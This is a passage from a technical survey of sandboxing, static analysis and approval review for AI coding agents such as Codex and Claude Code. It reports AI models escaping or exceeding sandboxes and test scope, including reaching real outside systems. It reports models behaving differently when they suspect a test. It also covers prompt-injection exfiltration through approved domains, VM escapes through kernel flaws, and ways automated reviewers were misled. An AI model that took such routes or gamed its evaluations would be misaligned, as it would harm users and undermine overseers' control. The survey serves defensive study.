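| Read-only | Reads freely, asks before editing | Asks first | Asks first |
| Workspace-write | Reads freely, edits in the workspace, asks before editing elsewhere | Runs routine commands in the sandbox | Off by default, asks first |
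| Full access | No limits | No limits | No limits |

The workspace consists of the current folder and the system's temporary folders. Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for others, presumably because users can restore earlier versions of files that are under version control. Even in workspace-write mode, commands cannot change the folder that stores the project's version history, so an agent that deleted the working files by mistake would leave that history intact. The September deletion destroyed the version history. Two folders of agent settings are also read-only, which prevents an agent from rewriting the instructions it keeps there.

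If a task involves several folders, the user can add them to the workspace. OpenAI presents this as a way to widen access without removing the sandbox. Users can also tell Codex never to ask for approval. The sandbox still applies, and the agent has to work within its limits.

A sandbox reduces interruptions because actions inside the boundary need no approval. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Most of the remaining prompts should concern actions that cross the boundary, so they are more likely to deserve attention. However, the figure does not show whether users judged those prompts more carefully or whether fewer harmful actions took place.

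How much a sandbox helps depends on how well its limits fit the work. Anthropic has described sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If a project needs a database or a new package server, the sandbox blocks the connection until a user changes the policy. Users who tire of updating the policy may turn the sandbox off.

### Why a process cannot loosen its own limits

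Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp in 2005 so that people could safely run strangers' calculations on their computers. Once a process had switched it on, the process could do little except exit and use files it already had open. If it tried anything else, the kernel terminated it. A later version lets a program choose which system calls to keep. In both versions, a process can't remove the restrictions once they are in place.

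A process can add a second filter to the first, and the kernel then applies both. The process keeps only those of its current permissions that the new filter also allows, so adding a filter can never give it new ones. Child processes inherit the filters. Landlock follows the same principle.

The restriction has to work this way because the kernel cannot distinguish trustworthy instructions from untrustworthy ones within a process. If a test runner could remove its own limits, so could any test it loaded. Wider access must therefore come from a trusted component outside the sandbox. That component can perform an operation for the confined process, as the proxy does when it opens a connection, or it can stop the command and rerun it in a wider sandbox or without one. Rerunning the command repeats every step, including those that already succeeded, which may cause trouble if one of them sent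 a message or changed a database.

A component outside the sandbox can become the weak point. In Claude Code, this component is a privileged process that decides whether to enforce the sandbox's limits on each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command without those limits.

The first version of Cowork avoided the problem by running the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no component had the authority to grant an exception. However, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so that the agent could still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic judged that the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confined the code.

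### How sandboxes failed in 2026

#### Flaws in the boundary

In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine and into the host Mac. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June. But a virtual machine has its own copy of the kernel, so updating the Mac would not have fixed the flaw there.

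Anthropic had reportedly moved Cowork to its cloud by default, which removed the immediate risk for most users, but SC Media UK said people who still ran it locally were exposed. Accomplish AI advised them to restrict the folders the agent could reach and to apply strict system protection.

Anthropic lists six main mechanisms that isolate Cowork's virtual machine. Two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and should survive if the agent takes full control of the guest. The other four depend on that kernel, so a kernel flaw of this type could defeat them. The advice about folders suggests that what the host had shared with the guest also mattered. A virtual machine's strength therefore depends on which limits the hypervisor enforces and which it leaves to the guest.

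#### Flaws in network filtering

In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, that could let an agent leak data to a forbidden server through an approved one. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, quotes AIR's co-founder as saying the flaw is very hard to patch because the sandbox never contacts the attacker's server directly. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time and did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment to the reporter. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

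Anthropic had a related problem with Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's credentials.

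Anthropic concluded that approving a domain gives access to every function on it, such as storing files or sending messages. Its fix worked because Anthropic runs the service and can recognise the session's credentials. A general-purpose sandbox cannot easily do the same for every server its customers approve, which may be part of Vercel's difficulty.

These cases also weaken a claim in Anthropic's announcement of the Claude Code sandbox, which said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". A sandbox can isolate code only from what its policy forbids. Anthropic later wrote that standard components such as gVisor, seccomp and hypervisors had been dependable, while its own network proxy had failed. The escape through the Linux kernel shows that widely used components can fail too, but their long exposure to attackers is a good reason to prefer them to new ones.

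#### Files that outside programs act on

*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports research by Pillar Security on how agents can escape a sandbox without a kernel flaw. The agent writes a file where the policy permits, and a trusted program on the host, such as a code editor, later follows the file's contents as instructions with the user's full access.

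The read-only folders in Codex guard against part of this problem, because they hold files that version-control tools and Codex itself take instructions from. They do not cover every file that a program on the host might take instructions from.

Claude Code had a similar weakness, except that the files came from attackers who had contributed to a project, not from the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could launch a program before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads and runs such settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

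A list of protected folders cannot cover the program that the agent was asked to write, and the sandbox no longer limits that program once the user runs it outside. Static analysis, code review and tests in a separate environment have to catch any harmful code before the user does so.

#### Secrets and excess access inside

A sandbox also fails if somebody puts too much inside it, such as an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. Anthropic says that most of its security tests have no internet connection and that it tells the model so. The models in these four incidents had also been told that they had no connection, although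 they did.

Such mistakes can stay hidden for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It didn't find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

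In a separate test, evaluators at the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time, but no longer is.

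The usual way to protect secrets is to keep them out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version makes them available while it installs the software a project needs, then removes them before the agent starts work. By default, it also disconnects the agent from the internet at that point.

This fails if the agent needs a secret for its job, such as publishing code on GitHub. Claude Code's web version handles this with a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent has only a limited credential that the proxy accepts. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch, then adds the real credential and forwards the request. Code that takes over the sandbox can still misuse the permitted branch, but it cannot steal the user's GitHub credential.

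### Whether a model uses an opening

A sandbox flaw causes harm only if some code exploits it. An attacker may supply that code, but an agent can also exploit the flaw while trying to finish a task. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox this way.

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which it deliberately weakened the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the UK test.

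*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the result as a lower tendency to escape, which is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean a lower ability. The test measured how often a model used an opening that Anthropic had left for it, not whether the model could break a sound sandbox. The same release also improved the model's skill at finding security flaws.

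If each scenario independently carried a 3.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* scenarios would be 1 − 0.969<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 50% for 22 scenarios. Ordinary tasks probably offer openings for violations far less often than a test built around them, so this calculation does not predict how often violations occur in normal use. It does show why a developer should repair a known weakness even if the model seldom exploits it.

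The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings in a separate set of audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of those transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

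cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large this effect is or in which direction it works. If suspicion makes the model more careful, it would use openings more often in real work than the 3.1% suggests.

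## Using static analysis to configure and verify a sandbox

Static analysis can't establish facts that are only known when the code runs, and a sandbox enforces its limits regardless of the code's purpose. Published systems combine the two in three ways. Some analyse the code first and then run it in a sandbox. Others use the analysis to write the sandbox's policy, so that the limits fit the program. A third group uses it to verify that the code cannot bypass the sandbox. If the analysis misses something, the consequences are different in each arrangement.

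| Arrangement | What the analysis produces | If the analysis overlooks an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A decision to run the code, refuse it or ask a person | The code runs inside limits that do not depend on the analysis |
| Policy writing | A list of effects for the sandbox to permit | The sandbox blocks the effect, and legitimate work may fail |
| Verification | Confirmation that every effect passes through the sandbox | The code can act outside the sandbox |

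### Analysis first, then a container

In a PhD thesis, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes a sequence called the Commit Boundary pattern. It handles each program that an agent writes in five steps:

1. A parser builds the program's syntax tree. If the parser fails, the program does not run.
2. An analyser applies a set of rules, typically 50 to 100, that look for system calls, network use and file access. It then computes a risk score.
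3. If the score is above a threshold, the system asks a person for approval. If it has no person to ask, it blocks the program.
4. The program runs in a container with limits on its time, memory and network access.
5. If the program finishes without an error, the system validates its output and only then returns the result to the agent.

Programs run only in the container, even after a person has approved them, whereas Codex's allow rules let an approved command run outside the sandbox.

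Maloyan puts the delay at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when a container has to start from nothing. Starting the container accounts for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of this, and a pool of containers kept ready would cut that part to about 0.05 seconds. The thesis states these figures, but its table of measured delays covers only other defences.

The evidence on security is indirect too. Commit Boundary is one of six defences in the software module MCPSec. In 847 attack scenarios with three language models, the module reduced the average success rate of attacks from 53.7% to 12.4%. That result covers all six defences, and most of the others control messages between agents and tools instead of examining code. It does not measure how many dangerous programs the risk rules catch or how many harmless ones they stop. Nobody had deployed the module in production when Maloyan wrote the thesis.

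The sequence also wastes information, because the container's limits are set beforehand and the analyser's findings don't change them. If the limits permit network access, even a program that only adds up numbers gets it. This matters because many attacks use only what the sandbox permits. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of agents that run code, found that isolation alone did not stop such attacks. Validating the output may come too late, since a program with a network connection can send data away before it finishes.

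### Letting the analysis write the policy

A sandbox meant for every program has to permit whatever any program might need. According to *B-Side* (2024), Android's filter for all applications blocks only 17 of 271 system calls on ARM processors. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks 43 of more than 350 by default. An analyser can produce a tighter filter by working out which calls a particular program could make.

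*SYSPART* (2023) describes how an earlier tool, sysfilter, limits the system calls a compiled program can make. Sysfilter builds a call graph, a map of which functions each function can call, and collects every system call the program can reach through it. It then adds code to the program that installs a seccomp filter as the program loads, permitting only those system calls. B-Side uses symbolic execution, which follows the program with symbols in place of actual values, to find which system calls each point in the program can make. The tool in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) can also run the program after the static analysis to correct the result.

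If the sandbox permits exactly the effects that the analyser lists, the program cannot go beyond them, even if the analyser was wrong. If the list omits an effect, the program's attempt at it fails. B-Side treats such failures as unacceptable in production, so it tries to identify every possible call. This makes the list longer and gives the program access it never uses.

However, a policy derived from a program permits whatever the program was written to do. If an agent writes a script that deletes a live project, a correct analysis lists the deletion and the resulting sandbox allows it. These filters mainly protect a trusted program that an attacker might take over while it runs, because the attacker cannot make calls the program never needed. When the code itself is suspect, somebody has to check the list of operations against a separate policy before the sandbox enforces it.

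System-call filters have two further drawbacks for agents. Seccomp cannot filter by file name, so a filter that lets an agent delete one file lets it delete others. Also, when an agent runs a Python script, the filter applies to the interpreter. Analysis of the interpreter lists the calls that any Python script might need, so the resulting filter is nearly as broad as a general-purpose one.

Some tools tighten the policy further by producing one filter for a server's start-up and another for its normal work. However, *SysComb* (2026) reports that each existing solution requires changes to the application, a modified kernel, or a trusted component outside the kernel that gives attackers another target.

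#### Permission manifests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) derives policies from source code and expresses them in terms that a person can review. It covers servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all of the agent's access. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, similar to an Android app's permission list, that names the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files, deleting files or making outgoing connections.

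A language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, with a reason for each permission. It does this five times, and a second model merges the drafts into a final version. The models may miss some effects, so this is not a sound analysis.

The manifest lists only general permissions, without specific files or addresses. When the server starts, the user narrows each permission, for example to reading a single folder. A container that starts with no access enforces these narrower permissions. AgentBound stops the run if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest does not include.

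Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About three-quarters never replied. Developers accepted 17 of the 21 manifests they judged and rejected 4, which gives the paper's reported accuracy of 80.9%. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96.4%. That figure overstates how well the models did, because most servers need few of the permissions and an empty manifest would also agree on many. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the models had left out, which would break part of a server until somebody corrected the manifest.

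The researchers then ran malicious servers in the container. Four were altered versions of harmless servers, with manifests taken from the harmless originals. AgentBound stopped two that tried to contact an address other than the approved one. It did not stop one that told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through a permitted tool. It also failed to stop a database attack that used only the server's legitimate access. If a manifest had been derived from the altered code, it might have included the attacker's address too, and the user would have had to notice it.

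The container added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start-up and less than a millisecond to each later operation. A server usually starts once per session, so users would hardly notice the delay.

### Verifying that code cannot avoid the sandbox

Google's Native Client is the best-known early system in which an analyser verifies the sandbox itself. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a way for browsers to run machine code from untrusted websites at nearly full speed. Inspecting such code for forbidden instructions was not enough, because x86 instructions vary in length, and a program that jumps into the middle of one can execute something different from what the checker read. The ParseGap study found a similar problem with shell commands.

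Native Client's validator accepts only code that follows a set of rules. The code cannot change after it loads, and it cannot contain instructions that call the operating system directly. No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary. A jump to a fixed address must land on an instruction that the validator has checked. Before a jump to a computed address, the code must round the address down to a multiple of 32.

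Yee and colleagues prove that a program obeying these rules can never reach an unchecked instruction. Suppose that it did, starting from a checked one. It could have got there in only three ways:

- It continued to the next instruction. But the validator reads straight through the program, so it checked that instruction too.
- It jumped to a fixed address. But the validator confirmed that every such address holds a checked instruction.
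- It jumped to a computed address. The address is a multiple of 32, and since no instruction crosses a boundary, a checked instruction starts there.

The processor's memory protection keeps the program from reading or writing data outside its own region. The program can affect the outside world only by calling a trusted runtime, which controls which actions are allowed.

Rice's theorem does not apply here, because the rules concern only the program's text. A harmless program that breaks a rule has to be recompiled with a compiler that follows the rules. Google supplied a modified compiler for this, but it is not part of the trusted computing base, because the validator checks its output.

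The validator was fewer than 600 C statements long and checked about 30 megabytes of code per second. Obeying the rules slowed programs by about 5% on average. The validator still had critical defects at first, which the developers found by testing it with random instructions. They also put a second sandbox around the first to filter system calls. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) addressed the risk of such defects in Lightweight Fault Isolation, a sandbox of the same kind for ARM processors. It presented a machine-checked proof that no program the sandbox's verifier accepts can read outside the program's own memory region.

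Yee and colleagues considered Native Client unsuitable for code that needs to start other programs, open files directly or use the network freely, all of which coding agents do. Google has since discontinued Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which has similar restrictions.

### A wrapper around each effect

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) applies verification to programs that do need files and networks. These programs are the tools that agents call, which often come from outside developers. An agent chooses a tool by reading an ordinary-language description that may be out of date or incomplete. Adam and colleagues assume that the developer may be careless and that the model may follow injected instructions, but they trust the user and the policy.

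Their system has four parts:

- A static analyser lists each tool's possible effects in a summary called a synopsis, which also records which of the tool's inputs can influence each effect.
- The tool's developer replaces each operation that has an effect, such as writing a file, with a wrapped version. The wrapper is a small sandbox that receives limits with each call and checks the operation against them just before carrying it out.
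- A second pass of the analyser confirms that the tool contains no unwrapped effects and that no instruction could alter the limits on their way to a wrapper.
- A policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy before every call. It refuses the call, or allows it and sends limits for that call only.

The analyser looks for library functions such as "write to a file" instead of the system calls they make. The same system call can write to a file, a network connection or another program, so a policy about system calls would be hard to relate to what the user wants. If a tool makes system calls directly, the analyser has to reject it or record a very broad effect.

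#### The write_file example

The example tool has a one-line description saying that it writes text to a file. In simplified form, its code is:

```
write_file(path, content):
    send_metrics("write_file", length(content))
    write(path, content)
```

The first instruction sends usage statistics over the network, but the description does not mention this. Adam and colleagues added the instruction to a real tool server to imitate a recent data leak.

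The synopsis has three entries: the path influences a file write, the content influences a file write, and the content influences a network write. The last entry exposes the hidden transmission. Only the length of the content leaves the machine, but the entry appears because the length is computed from the content. The synopsis does not distinguish between sending a file's size and sending the file.

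The example policy denies everything by default and makes exceptions. It allows network writes unless the session involves sensitive data, and it allows file writes inside the workspace folder if the user has asked for a file to be edited.

At first the engine has to refuse the tool even for an open-source project, because the path arrives with each call and could lead anywhere. The developer receives an error explaining this and changes the code:

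```
write_file(path, content, limits):
    send_metrics("write_file", length(content))
    sandboxed_write(path, content, limits)
```

The second pass confirms that the file write now goes through a wrapper and that the limits reach it unchanged. When the agent next calls the tool on the open-source project, the engine allows the call and tells the wrapper to limit writes to the workspace folder. The wrapper checks the actual path against that limit, so it allows a new test file in the workspace but blocks a change to the user's shell settings.

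On a proprietary project, the policy forbids network writes. The metrics call still has no wrapper, and the engine refuses the agent's whole call if it includes an unwrapped effect that the policy does not allow. The user's code stays private, but the agent also loses the harmless file write. If the developer wrapped the metrics call too, the system could block the transmission and keep the rest.

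Another tool on the same server only produces a plan and has no outside effects, so it needs no wrapper and the engine can allow it under any policy.

### How the combination compared with simpler protections

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios. Each scenario had an intended version that a good safeguard should allow and a harmful version that it should block.

In the key-file scenario, a developer asks the agent to save an access key in the project folder and add instructions to the command shell's global settings file. In the harmful version, the agent guesses the wrong folder for the key. In the private-code scenario, a developer uses one tool server for both an open-source library and a proprietary application, and the harmful version includes the hidden metrics call. In the publishing scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes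 the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key only in the harmful version.

The researchers compared their hybrid with three alternatives: no protection, the synopsis and policy engine alone, and Anthropic's sandbox under one fixed policy for the whole server.

| Case | No protection | Fixed sandbox | Static analysis alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key file, intended | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
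| Key file, harmful | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Private code, intended | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Private code, harmful | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Publishing, intended | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Publishing, harmful | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Total right | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With no protection, the system allowed everything and so failed in all three harmful versions.

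The fixed sandbox did no better overall. It stopped the key from going into the wrong folder, but it also blocked the change to the shell's settings that the user had requested, because its policy forbids writing to those files. It let the hidden metrics through and allowed the secret key to be published, since it permitted network access and could not detect that the data was sensitive. A stricter policy without network access would have blocked both leaks, but it would also have prevented the user from publishing anything.

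Static analysis alone made one mistake. It refused all the writes in the intended version of the key-file scenario because it could not establish that the tool would write only to acceptable places. Its correct results were also cruder than the table suggests. When the publishing scenario involved a secret key, it blocked every shell command, whereas the hybrid could hide the file with the key and let the agent publish the rest of the project.

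Much of the gap between three and five correct results may come from a better policy rather than from combining the two layers. Both the static analysis and the hybrid received a policy suited to each situation, including whether the session involved sensitive data, but the fixed sandbox received no such information. The wrappers made the difference in only one of the six cases, though a user would have noticed the failure in that case.

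The experiment assumed a correct policy for each request, supplied by what the researchers call an oracle. A real system would need a person or a model to write the policies, and either could misjudge what the user wants or fail to recognise a secret. The test shows that the mechanism can enforce a good policy, but not whether anyone can supply one for every call.

The researchers recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under each protection. Replaying makes the comparison fair because each protection is tested on the same actions. But a recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal, so the results do not show whether an agent would have found another way to finish the task or cause the harm.

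All the sessions used one tool server, written in Rust, whose strict type system makes effects relatively easy to find. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where a program can decide while it is running which function a name refers to. Adam and colleagues expect a sound analysis of those languages to be much harder and to refuse legitimate calls more often. Developers also have to add the wrappers themselves. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, the user needs proof that the running program is the one the analyser examined. The researchers suggest using security hardware for this.

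If the engine refuses a step partway through a task, the earlier steps have already taken effect and may leave files half changed. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the steps of a request as a single transaction that either completes or changes nothing, but they have not built this.

### From tools to code that agents write

A developer writes a tool once, and the analyser can examine it long before anyone uses it, whereas an agent runs a script seconds after writing it, usually with no developer available to add wrappers. The agent's script is easier to handle in one way, because the harness already has the exact code and does not need proof from a remote server.

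There is little research on this case. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one paper under static analysis of agent-generated code. That paper introduces a benchmark of 105 programming tasks, on which the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. Like the study by Lunghi and colleagues, it measures flaws in the finished software, not danger to the host.

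*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, the closest counterpart to the Brown system for code that agents write themselves. Instead of calling tools directly, the agent writes a short program in the programming language Scala. To open a file or a connection, the program needs a capability, which is an unforgeable value that grants that access. The compiler works out which capabilities each part of the program can use and rejects any part that can use more than it declares. The compiler also bans language features that could hide a capability.

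TACIT divides the work much as the Brown system does. The compiler verifies that the program can reach files only through a trusted library. The library checks each path while the program runs and blocks any outside the approved folder. Because the library contains the checks, the agent does not have to add wrappers.

The compiler can also keep secrets from leaking. TACIT puts secret data in a sealed container that accepts only functions with no capabilities. A program can count the words in a secret document, for example, but cannot send the document or the result anywhere.

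Odersky and colleagues tested two models in 131 trials each, most of which included injected instructions to reveal secrets. Neither model leaked anything when the secrets were in sealed containers. When the secrets were ordinary text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. So the protection did not depend on how well the model resisted manipulation.

Writing in a restricted language had little effect on the agents' performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer-service tests, the compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs, and the models usually fixed them within one or two attempts.

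*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) objects to relying on verification for generated code. A proof holds only if its assumptions about the compiler and hardware are true. If one is false, the code runs with full authority and nobody receives a warning. Each newly generated program also needs a new proof. The paper proposes giving generated code no authority. The code would only suggest effects, and a fixed program, the mediator, would carry out those that match the original request.

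The paper's example is a disk driver that is asked to write to block 100 but proposes writing to block 200. Block 200 is a legal address and the data comes from an approved source, so a permissions check alone would allow the write. The mediator refuses it because it doesn't match the original request. This check is stricter than the wrappers in the Brown system, which would let an agent overwrite the wrong file in the right folder.

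Hu and colleagues argue for this position without an implementation or measurements. Their objection that repeated proofs take time is weaker against TACIT, whose compiler usually checks a program in under a second. Their point about assumptions does apply, since TACIT depends on the Scala compiler and its own library being correct. But a mediator needs an exact specification of the right result, which exists for a disk write but not for a request to fix some failing tests.

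Both TACIT and the Brown system lose their static guarantees when a program starts another program, such as a compiler, a test runner or a version-control tool, because each analysis covers only the language it was built for. The Brown prototype handles shell commands by making their file changes temporary, checking the changes when the command ends, and sending network requests through a proxy. Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. When an agent runs a project's tests, the protection still comes mainly from limits on the running process.

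## Granting access one request at a time

Limits on a running process sometimes block work that the user wants done. A project's tests may need a package from a server that the policy does not list, or a build may need to write a file outside the project folder. A designer can keep the sandbox narrow and let the agent request an exception when it reaches a limit, instead of widening the sandbox for every command.

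### What happens to a request

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes the steps:

1. The agent works inside the sandbox, where routine commands run without review.
2. When an action needs more access, the agent makes a boundary request for that exact action.
3. Codex holds the action back and passes the request to a reviewer, either the user or a model.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.

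The action awaiting approval might be a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the writable folders, a call to an outside tool, or a visit to a new website in the agent's browser. Approving it does not change the sandbox, so the agent's next command runs under the same limits as before.

According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. With a one-time approval, the user can read and judge the single command. A session approval means fewer interruptions, but it also covers commands the agent has not written yet, so the user has to trust that whole type of action. Approvals that last beyond the session increase this risk.

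### How carefully people review

Users have usually reviewed these requests themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that the company reported in March. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but they may do so because they would do the work differently, which does not show that they would notice a dangerous command.

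Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, not in their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

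The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's block rate did not change.

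Anthropic paid for this study and used it to support a product decision, and the announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in these sessions. The testers also risked little by approving a dangerous command, so a developer guarding a live database would probably be more careful. But even someone three times as likely to refuse as the testers would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

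Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those the classifier reviewed. This is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

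### Auto-review in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, an option that sends Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox to a second agent instead of the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI separated the two roles because the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. They add that constant prompts also weaken security by leading users to turn the sandbox off or write very broad allow rules.

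The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only commands to look things up, but it rarely does. It considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. It mainly looks for actions that would send private data to untrusted places, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy data irreversibly. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

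Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the work and the user's sandbox setup.

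These counts don't measure safety, because a reviewer could approve 99% of requests whether or not it catches the dangerous ones. OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test this, so the researchers used synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading files. Including cases of deletion and tampering lowers that figure to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, when the reviewer allowed these extra cases, it was mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed.

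The usability figure is harder to interpret. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This implies a false-block rate of 0.9% if the users were always right, but Anthropic's tester study gives good reason to doubt that.

With each refusal, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. In more than half of cases, it then finds an acceptable solution. Codex stops the agent's turn if the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50. This limit is useful because repeated attempts raise the chance of a mistaken approval. If a reviewer independently missed 9.7% of dangerous requests, the chance of at least one approval would be 26% in three attempts and 64% in ten. Real attempts are not independent, because the reviewer can see the earlier ones, but an agent that can keep rewording its request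 still has an advantage.

The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also do not present Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. In the illustration above, nobody reviewed 92.8% of the actions, so the sandbox's limits were the only check on them.

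If the reviewer receives too many harmless requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary, for example by adding a specific folder to the workspace. Teaching the reviewer to approve these requests would not reduce their number and might make it more lenient towards other requests.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, reviews actions whether or not they cross a sandbox's boundary. It became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that recent versions start in auto mode for everyone using the terminal or VS Code, unless they choose otherwise.

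Deny and ask rules still apply first. The remaining actions fall into three tiers:

- **Tools that cannot change anything**, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that match the user's allow rules, except for rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
- **Edits inside the project folder** also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
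- **Everything else**, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

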